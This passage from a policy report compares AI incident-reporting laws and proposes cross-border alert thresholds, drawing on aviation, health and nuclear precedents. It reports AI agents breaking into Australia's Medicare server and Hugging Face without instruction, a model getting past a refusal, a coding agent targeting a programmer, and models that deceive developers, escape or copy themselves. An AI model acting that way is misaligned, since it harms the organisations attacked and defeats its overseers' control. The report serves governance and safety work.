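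In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Regulations may add to companies' obligations, but an order to agencies cannot change the definition in the statute.

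New York's law was at first quite different from California's, but an amendment brought it closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of this amendment, which became law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The main remaining difference in reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, Illinois enacted a law based on the other two in mid-2026, making it the third American state with a reporting law of this kind.

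A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes the drafting for not tying the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override would survive and nobody would have to report anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI, while states such as Michigan and Massachusetts draft their own bills.

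#### China

China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from cybersecurity law, not from rules written for AI. Since November 2025, a company that runs a network in China has had to report a serious cyber incident within four hours, or within one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. Severity depends on measures such as the amount of money lost or the number of people whose data leaked. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital could therefore have to report it within hours, but might not know that an AI was involved.

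China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity to act against the customer, keep the records and report to the authorities. This duty to report misuse is broader than any in the European or American laws because it has no minimum level of harm. The measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. This exemption covers most of what happens inside a laboratory.

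#### Everywhere else

Schwab and colleagues looked for AI incident reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions and found 27 operative provisions, against 78 places where they checked and confirmed that there was nothing. Ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all. Only six of the 27 provisions set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 attach no consequence to silence. As of 30 July 2026, no AI developer outside the EU was under a binding duty, already in force, to report a serious incident. (The survey left out the United States and China.)

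Outside the EU, most reporting duties fall on someone other than the developer. South Korea is the clearest example. Its general AI law places binding duties on the makers of the largest models, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting rule is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A draft notice for the largest models was out for consultation over the summer and may fill part of the gap. Japan's rules cover reporting within the government. Brazil requires its courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours, but its general AI bill is still before the legislature.

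Several of these countries route AI reports through an older system, such as the one for reporting cyber incidents or money laundering. This saves time, because the regulator already knows the firms and has power over them. But the old reporting criteria still apply, so even a serious AI failure may trigger no report if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money.

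A second survey had a similar result, though it measured something broader. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, scored 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Misuse, harmless escapes and tests

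It is especially important for a warning system to cover misuse, loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone, and problems during a developer's own testing. A report is of little use to other countries unless the authority that receives it is allowed to pass it on.

| | Misuse | Loss of control without harm | Testing inside the company | Passing a report abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | If a listed harm follows | No | Generally not, as it covers systems on the market | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
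| EU Code of Practice | If a listed harm or serious cybersecurity breach follows | Only in cases such as escaped weights | Partly, as signatories promise to track incidents across a model's whole life | As above |
| California | Only if it leads to deaths, injuries or a billion-dollar loss | Only if the model deceives its developer and catastrophic risk rises | Yes, except for deception that a test set out to provoke | No foreign recipient named |
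| China | Yes | Only if it causes a serious cyber incident or illegal content | Mostly exempt | No procedure in either set of measures |

The first three answers are the same for New York as for California because both use the same definition. South Korea's guidelines go further than any of these on one point, because a financial company should report an incident that *may* occur. However, they do not cover the company that built the model.

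None of the laws would clearly have brought the three incidents described in the previous section to a government's attention. The espionage campaign killed nobody and, as far as anyone knows, did not cost a billion dollars, so California's law would not have required a report even if it had been in force. The Code might have required one within five days, if a customer's cyberattacks count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The British test involved models under a government's supervision, and the Medicare breach physically harmed no one.

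Reporting rules are even weaker for near misses. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report one in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The Code defines near misses, but a developer has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to think its safety case for the model no longer holds. Even then, the developer sends the AI Office an update to a safety document, not an incident report.

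The EU has the clearest rule on passing reports abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have first agreed on how to protect it. Such agreements take time to negotiate, so a government that starts negotiating only when an emergency begins will be too late.

SB 53 allows California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach under the law, California officials could have told the federal government, which could have told Australia, but neither would have had to. The reports are exempt from public records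 requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the versions legislators see may have parts redacted as trade secrets.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, predict in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. They defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules will work, but add that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, tip-offs and the attorney general's suspicions.

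The law gives the state one way, at least in principle, to learn of a critical safety incident from someone other than the developer. Anyone may report an incident through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. State officials must review developers' reports, but they may choose whether to review reports from the public.

### How aviation got people to report

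American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

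The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it, since the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which runs aviation research and has no power to punish anybody. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes a problem on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip that NASA can detach.
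2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA sends the strip back with a date stamp, as proof that the person reported, and keeps no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details and add a selection of reports to a public database. If they see a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

Confidentiality has limits. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents, names included, to the authorities that investigate them.

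The protection from penalties is also limited. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case, again except for crimes and accidents. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person has no FAA violation in the previous five years, the case does not raise doubts about their competence, and they can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The date-stamped strip is the proof. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a personal incentive to report it quickly.

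The incentive works, and the system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has taken in about two million since 1976. The reports are very good at revealing problems such as a confusing chart or a runway sign that keeps misleading crews. They are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and a rule change or a news story can cause a surge. NASA does not normally verify the reports, and it cannot order an airline or the FAA to do anything. A process that allows ten days to post a form is also too slow when another country needs a warning the same night.

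### Would it work for a handful of AI companies?

The anonymity of pilots' reports would be hardest to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, many of whom could have misread an altitude near Denver on a given day, but perhaps a dozen companies build the most advanced AI models. A report that an unreleased model had spent several days attacking a company that hosts other people's models would identify the developer to anyone who follows the field. It might also identify the employee who reported it, if only twenty people had seen the logs.

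From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of critical safety incidents. Because there are so few developers, officials will have to choose between including very little information and letting readers work out which developers were involved.

The incentives also differ. A pilot who reports a mistake protects their own licence, whereas an engineer who reports a rogue agent usually exposes their employer and gains nothing from a waiver of the employer's fine. The waiver would not tempt a large developer much either, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Such a company probably worries more about lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, and NASA's system offers no protection against those. A law could bar plaintiffs from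 using a promptly filed report in court, but that would take evidence away from victims, who often have little else. That seems reasonable for near misses, which have no victims, but not when somebody has been hurt.

The most useful lesson is probably to separate the body that receives reports from the one that punishes. The European AI Office receives incident reports and also supervises the companies that send them, much as the FAA did in 1975. California does a little better, since the Office of Emergency Services takes the reports and only the attorney general can sue. But nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. India comes closest to the aviation model. Schwab and colleagues found that its 2025 guidelines propose a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and that a committee on AI in finance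 recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. India was the only one of the twenty jurisdictions to leave out penalties on purpose.

Airlines have a second source of safety information that might suit AI better. Many of them routinely analyse data from their aircraft's flight recorders, looking for things like unstable landings, and the FAA agrees not to use this data for punishment except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. The data doesn't depend on anyone being willing to report a problem or remembering it correctly. AI developers already hold the equivalent in their logs. A neutral body could ask them for counts of certain events in a standard format, such as each time an agent tried to get past an access control. That would reveal trends across companies, which no one can currently see. Schwab and colleagues found that every duty in their survey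 requires one organisation to report on itself, and that no country has created a body to combine the reports.

Such a body could receive confidential reports of near misses and publish lessons from them. It could not replace an alert to another government, because the government receiving the alert has to know which model is involved and which of its own servers to check. The alert would have to name the developer, even if the name were not made public.

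### Protecting the people who speak up

If a developer decides not to report an incident, its staff may be the only other people who know. In their report to the governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside testers. SB 53 adopted the first recommendation, forbidding a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" or use a contract to stop one from speaking up. If a covered employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update anyone who uses it every month and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

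*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a strange log file is not clearly covered, and neither is a contractor.

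To be protected by SB 53, an employee must also reveal either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. The attack on Hugging Face was not reportable, so keeping quiet about it would not have broken SB 53. An employee who exposed it would probably have needed an older California law that protects people who report other offences, such as computer intrusion. New York has no equivalent protection for AI staff.

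European rules are wider. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, so it may again not cover someone who reports an event that the Act doesn't require anyone to report.

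SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who report to a foreign government. An OpenAI employee who had emailed the Australian government in August, while the company was still investigating, would have risked their job with no protection from SB 53. If they had gone to the attorney general instead, American officials would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

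## Which events must be reported abroad

Even when a developer reports an incident promptly, officials must decide whether to notify other countries. Governments have not yet agreed on a detailed threshold for AI incidents. Health officials have used one for health events since 2007, and researchers have tested it on nearly 200 real and invented cases.

### The health rule

The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement among nearly all the world's countries. Each country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". The threshold is low because the event only has to be a possible emergency. WHO's director-general decides later whether it is one.

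Annex 2 of the regulations is a flowchart that officials follow to work out which events qualify. The current version, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sorts events into three groups:

- Four diseases always require notification, even for a single case. They are smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.
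- Some diseases always require an assessment, because they have spread quickly across borders before. They include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola.
- Any other event that might concern other countries also requires an assessment, even if nobody knows the cause. An amendment now gives clusters of severe respiratory disease as an example. It took effect in most countries in September 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

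The assessment consists of four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. If not, it waits and reassesses when it knows more. The guidance makes it easy to answer yes. An event can count as serious even with few or no cases if the risk is high enough, or if the country needs outside help to investigate it. Inquiries about the event from foreign officials or journalists are a sign that trade restrictions may follow.

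National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If they know too little to answer the four questions, they should still keep WHO informed and consult it. Countries also have 24 hours, as far as practicable, to pass on evidence of a health risk outside their territory when infected people or contaminated goods have crossed a border.

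The rule covers more than infections. By December 2011 the United States had reported 24 events, half of them linked to influenza, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. The others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

None of the four questions is about whether somebody caused the outbreak on purpose. Countries must share what they know about an unexpected event "irrespective of origin or source".

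### How consistently officials apply it

Officials using this test catch most of the important events but disagree a lot about the others. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the 193 national offices that handle notifications, and 142 replied (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*). Seven experts judged five of the events notifiable and four not, and could not agree about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

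The typical office recognised four of the five notifiable events, but correctly judged only two of the other four not notifiable. Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Officials differed on how imminent international spread has to be, and on whether a local outbreak of bacteria resistant to every antibiotic was "unusual", since doctors, in a sense, expect resistance to grow.

Most offices (64%) broke the two-yes rule at least once. This reduced notifications overall, because some officials answered yes twice and then decided that the event did not need reporting. Breaking the rule seems to have helped. Under strict use of the rule, the typical office would have cleared only one of the four harmless events and would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones.

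Applying the test strictly to real events had a similar result. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012), one investigator applied the four questions to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The test flagged 44 of the 46 events they judged to be of international concern, and 80 of the 129 they judged not to be. Edelstein and colleagues considered this many false alarms acceptable while countries sent few notifications.

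The investigator's answers on seriousness matched the experts' judgments in hindsight only 50% of the time, and those on unusualness 58%, compared with 81% for spread and 96% for trade restrictions. This is a bad sign for AI, because officials have so little experience of how AI incidents spread that they would have to rely more on seriousness and unusualness.

In a survey of 133 of the national offices that use the test, 95% found it always or usually useful (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*). In interviews, though, officials considered it less applicable to bioterrorism and to chemical or radioactive spills.

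The reason may be that their offices rarely see the evidence. Almost all had access to data on new kinds of influenza, but only 34% had access to data on bioterrorist attacks and 29% to data on radioactive spills. A health ministry may have to hear about a deliberate release from the police before it can report it. An AI contact point in a technology ministry would have the same problem if the cyber agency held the evidence. Approval also takes time, and 40% of the offices needed it from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO.

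### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrowed from the health rule, and from finance, nuclear safety and other fields, to design an equivalent for AI. They began with 27 possible considerations and kept the ones that officials would need for the decision and could realistically establish. An assessor works through the resulting eight criteria in order:

1. Cause: did an AI system help bring the event about? The assessor notes how confident the answer is.
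2. Scope: does an existing exemption apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: has a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone extracted a model's weights, or has the developer lost control of a model?
4. Pattern: does the event share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: does the harm fall into a recognised category, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic"?
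6. Spread: does containing the event require countries to work together?
7. Permanence: would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each event has one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. An event qualifies directly by meeting the third criterion or by causing severe harm that crosses borders. "Alert" means that other governments should receive information or support, because the event matters across borders or revealed a shared weakness without doing severe harm. Everything else is a "discard", including events that an AI system did not help cause.

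The middle outcome improves on the health rule, whose only option between notifying and not notifying is an informal consultation. Governments will often stay silent if their only alternative is to report a full emergency.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Serious attack in several countries |
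| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian military intelligence runs AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |
| A Russian-linked network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and permanence |
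| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Police in India foil an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

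The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events in which the AI system's role was easy to identify. Three of the other results show where officials might struggle.

The ricin case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. A link to AI is normally unconfirmed in the first hours of a real attack, so a strict reading of that criterion would exclude the early warnings that a notification channel is meant to deliver. The confidence level helps only if a rating of "possible" is enough for the assessment to continue.

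The coding agent was the only incident that Gomez and colleagues classified as loss of control. It received just an alert, even though loss of developer control is supposed to trigger escalation at once. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it was hard to say whose control it had escaped. But that uncertainty is also a reason to escalate, because nobody is known to be able to stop an agent whose operator is unknown.

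The assessors rated the sexualised images and the psychological harm as severe after counting all the victims together. But in no single category did either meet the scale's numerical descriptions of "severe", which don't cover distress or loss of dignity well. The decision to escalate therefore depended partly on judgement.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They also designed and marked the test themselves. Haustein and colleagues gave the same health cases to officials in many countries and compared their answers. Nobody has yet done this for AI, so we cannot tell how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

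### How serious events slip through

The ten cases also showed Gomez and colleagues four weaknesses in current laws, which they compared with the European Union's rules for banks.

Most laws require a report only after harm has occurred. SB 53, for instance, covers the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury, which the developer may never hear about. Gomez and colleagues say the law also covers theft that leads to property damage, but the enacted text does not (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025), so the gap is wider than they suggest. They think countries should be warned before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the effect.

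Laws also tend to treat events one at a time. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, and SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk refer to "a single incident". Sidhu and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer failures at financial firms, already requires firms to count repeated failures together. When similar failures with the same apparent cause happen at least twice in six months, a firm must report them as one major incident if together they meet the thresholds in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Most firms must check for such repeats every month.

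Some legal thresholds are too vague for a company to test, and others are precise but exclude serious events. The EU AI Act covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer reading a log cannot easily tell whether one has occurred. SB 53's casualty and damage figures are clear enough, but Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall far below them.

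DORA is in between. An incident counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include:

- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU countries
- losses above €100,000
- coverage in the media

Banks already measure most of these things. AI developers could also measure some of them, such as the number of users affected and how long an agent ran unsupervised, but nobody has agreed on the figures.

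The last weakness is that reporting laws assume an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 people a week who used ChatGPT showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This did not become an incident on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues propose to treat it as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal rate and reporting when the rate jumps. This would need common definitions and continuous data from developers. It seems better suited to routine data sharing than to urgent alerts, since a slow rise in an already widespread harm does not require immediate notice.

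### Leaving intent out

Gomez and colleagues decided against adding a question about whether somebody meant to cause the harm. Officials can rarely answer it when they first assess an event, and they do not need the answer to decide whether other countries should know. The precedent is the International Health Regulations. The 1969 version covered only three diseases, as *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains, while the 2005 version covers any illness that could threaten people, whatever its source.

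The incidents of 2026 support leaving intent out of the reporting criteria. Hugging Face could only guess who or what had broken in. Services Australia had to close the Medicare portal whether a criminal, a teenager or an unsupervised agent had found the flaw. Asking about intent would also give a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait, much as OpenAI waited to finish its investigation.

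The argument for including intent is that misuse and loss of control call for different responses. A person misusing a model can read the news and change tactics, so a warning may have to stay secret. Police will also want evidence. These differences affect what a warning should contain and who may read it, but not whether to send one. Similarly, under the health regulations, a deliberate outbreak must be reported like any other, but the "health measures" that the regulations govern exclude law enforcement and security measures.

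DORA shows the problem with including intent in a reporting threshold. Malicious, unauthorised access to a bank's critical systems always counts as a major incident, even if nobody yet knows the effects. This works well for ordinary hackers. But if an AI agent broke in with nobody directing it, the bank's lawyers could question whether the access was malicious, and if it didn't count as malicious, the incident might not cross enough of the other thresholds. A rule that required only unauthorised access would cover both cases.

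### A list of precursors

Misuse often does damage that officials can count, such as money stolen, patients turned away from a hospital or organisations attacked, so a reporting threshold based on harm works tolerably well. The big exception is help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because reporting after the harm would be too late.

There are fewer numbers to go by for loss of control. An agent that copies itself to a rented server has not hurt anybody, and if it does later, there may be no time left for a warning. Officials therefore need a list of precursors that are reportable on their own, as a single case of smallpox is. Existing rules and proposals contain enough material to write that list.

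| Precursor | Where it appears | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Gomez and colleagues; the EU Code of Practice; SB 53, if someone is hurt | The copying, if its security is good, but not what the thief does next |
| A model gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon | Gomez and colleagues | Conversations on its own service, but nothing if the user runs an open-weight model |
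| A model is running and its developer cannot stop it | Gomez and colleagues; SB 53, if someone is hurt | Perhaps the escape, but not every copy |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | SB 53, if it shows a higher catastrophic risk | Only what gets past the deception |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's systems | OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | The agent's actions, if the company keeps its logs and reads them |
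| Several smaller events share a cause | DORA; Gomez and colleagues | Its own events, but not those of other developers |

The list would work better in two parts, like the lists of diseases in Annex 2. Stolen weights, help with a mass-casualty weapon and a model that its developer cannot stop would always require notification. These events are rare and meet the conditions Gomez and colleagues set for warning before harm. Deception, break-ins and clusters of smaller events would always require an assessment, because they range from trivial to very serious.

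"Real help" with a weapon needs a limit, or a chatbot explaining school chemistry would trigger an alert. SB 53 has a sensible one, which excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Applying this limit would take weapons specialists, and a developer may not have any on staff.

"Cannot stop it" is deliberately narrower than the usual definition of a loss-of-control event. If every agent that briefly exceeded its permissions triggered an automatic notification, contact points would soon stop reading the notifications. An agent that escaped but has since stopped would still need an assessment if it had broken into someone else's systems.

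The list is practical because developers can see at least part of every item on it. Deception is the item they can see least. If alignment turns out to be hard, deception is also the most important item, and a year without reports of it would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### The Medicare breach as a test case

Existing laws did not clearly cover the Medicare breach, but a slightly adapted version of the health rule would have made it notifiable on 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had a record of it.

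| Health question | Version for AI | Answer on 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Has the event done serious harm, or could it? | Arguable. The agent apparently reached no patient records, but anyone could have used the same flaw to run instructions on a government server |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | The same | Yes. An agent had broken into a government system although nobody told it to |
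| Is there a risk of international spread? | Does the event affect other countries, or could it? | Yes. An American company's agent had entered an Australian server |
| Is there a risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might other countries restrict the system? | Probably not at that stage |

Two clear yes answers are enough to require a notification. If OpenAI had told the US government that day, the health deadlines would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email reached Australia. The deadlines would not have shortened the weeks before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in.

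To work, the rule would also need to change who must report. Health notifications normally come from the country where the event occurs, but in August Australia did not know that anything had occurred. The duty to pass on evidence of a risk abroad is a better model. Under it, the United States would have to report, because a US company had the logs.

The adapted questions are also too easy to satisfy. Almost any incident on a popular AI service involves more than one country, so the answer to the question about spread will nearly always be yes, and only one more yes is needed to require notification. By this test, the United States should also have notified Australia about the Claude-based assistant that hacked a gym's booking system.

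Events stop counting as "unusual" as they become more common. After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, officials may soon treat the next one as they treated antibiotic resistance, as worrying but expected. A more harmful breach than the one in Australia could then meet one fewer of the criteria for reporting.

The eight criteria avoid both problems. For spread, the assessor considers whether countries have to cooperate to contain the event. In the gym's case, the software supplier could contain it alone by fixing its system. Gomez and colleagues left novelty out of the criteria because they decided it was not a sufficient reason to escalate.

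The Medicare breach clearly meets the first two criteria, since OpenAI's logs showed the agent's activity and no exemption applies. The result depends on what "lost control" means in the third. If it includes an agent that breaks into a government server without being asked and goes unnoticed for weeks, the assessor escalates immediately. If it means that the developer cannot stop the agent, the assessor continues the assessment, because the run had long since ended.

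The assessor might next group the breach with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Their combined known harm would probably still fall short of severe. But containing the Medicare breach required two countries, because OpenAI had the evidence and only Services Australia could close the portal. There was no sign of permanent damage. The open flaw was a near miss, and an agent that hacks its way past a refusal could do the same elsewhere. Taken together, these findings lead to an alert.

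Australia would have heard about the incident in August under either reading. The alert seems better, since the agent had stopped and Services Australia needed a technical warning rather than a diplomatic crisis.

### The American wording

The United States proposed a much shorter threshold to China. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent described this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. China had not responded at the time, but the two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month. Before the talks, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans wanted to discuss cyberattacks that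 use AI and the misuse of AI agents.

Two rival countries can agree on this wording quickly, whereas a list of precursors might take years to negotiate. It should produce few messages, so senior officials will read them. It clearly covers major misuse, such as an attack on a power grid, and very likely covers the theft of a leading model's weights.

A national security threshold leaves out most earlier events. A model that deceives its developer inside a laboratory is a matter of national security only if someone decides that it is. Of the seven incidents that Gomez and colleagues thought deserved at least an alert, the exposed database, the vindictive coding agent and the sexualised images would almost certainly fall below the threshold, however many people the images harmed.

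It is also unclear whose national security counts. A break-in that looks minor to the government of the company responsible may look serious to the government that owns the server. Officials in Washington would probably not have called the Medicare breach a national security event for the United States. If the sending government considers only its own security, it will not report incidents that matter only to the receiving government. Each government would also decide in private, so the other could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened.

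Two short additions to the wording would help. The first is a list of events that always count, starting with stolen weights and a model that its developer cannot stop. The second is a provision, like the one in the health regulations, for consulting about less certain events. An official with a worrying but ambiguous log file could then ask the other side about it without declaring a national security event.

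## What the alert says and what it leaves out

An official warning another country usually has to write the message before knowing the answers to most of the recipient's questions. Nuclear safety officials have worked under a treaty on such warnings since 1986, and much of it applies to AI.

### What a country must report about a nuclear accident

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could affect safety in another country. The country responsible must then send information in two stages.

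The first message goes out "forthwith" to the countries that may be affected and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It only has to include the fact of the accident, its type, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Article 5 lists eight further items, which the country must send "promptly". Most of these have a rough equivalent for AI.

| Article 5 of the Convention | Equivalent for an AI incident |
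|---|---|
| Time, exact location and nature of the accident | When it happened, on whose systems, and what kind of event it was |
| Facility or activity involved | The model, its developer and the task it had |
| Assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop | Whether a person or the AI system seems responsible, and what may happen next |
| Characteristics of the release, such as its quantity and composition | What the attacker or the system took, changed or damaged |
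| Current and forecast weather and water conditions | Networks and services through which the harm could spread |
| Results of environmental monitoring | What the logs show so far |
| Protective measures outside the site, taken or planned | Accounts closed, servers isolated, users warned |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Whether the system is still running and could spread |

A country has to send these data only "as then available", and it may give an "assumed" cause, so it is not in breach if it doesn't know how much caesium has escaped. It must add to the information at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends, and respond promptly to questions from affected countries as far as is reasonably practicable. It may also mark information as confidential. The eight items are meant to help other countries limit the consequences, so none concerns who was to blame.

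The first message can be short because the recipient needs little information to make its first decisions. To decide whether to start testing milk, a neighbouring country needs the time, the place and the wind direction. The quantity of each isotope matters later, and the sender may need days to work it out.

Other warning systems are built around a short first message. Under a United Nations convention on industrial accidents, a country sends one early warning per incident, then follows up with information reports or cancels the warning (*Industrial Accident Notification System Manual*, 2018). An official who can easily withdraw a false alarm has less reason to wait for certainty. The European Union's system for radiological emergencies has a second type of message, which countries can send voluntarily about smaller events. In 2018, the IAEA's alert system gained short messages, encryption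 within its forms and a way to add to forms already published (IAEA, 2019).

### How the first facts changed in Australia

OpenAI's first account of the Medicare break-in was wrong on an important point. In an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, the company wrote that it had "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials" (things like passwords and access keys). By the end of the month, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model retrieved credentials and wrote files to the server, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

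OpenAI may well have reported its findings accurately both times. But a security team that reads "no evidence" is likely to put off changing its passwords. Knowing how much OpenAI had checked would have been more useful. If OpenAI had said, for example, "We have searched a third of the logs and found no stolen passwords", the team would have had reason to change them anyway. Albanese hedged more carefully on 24 September, saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

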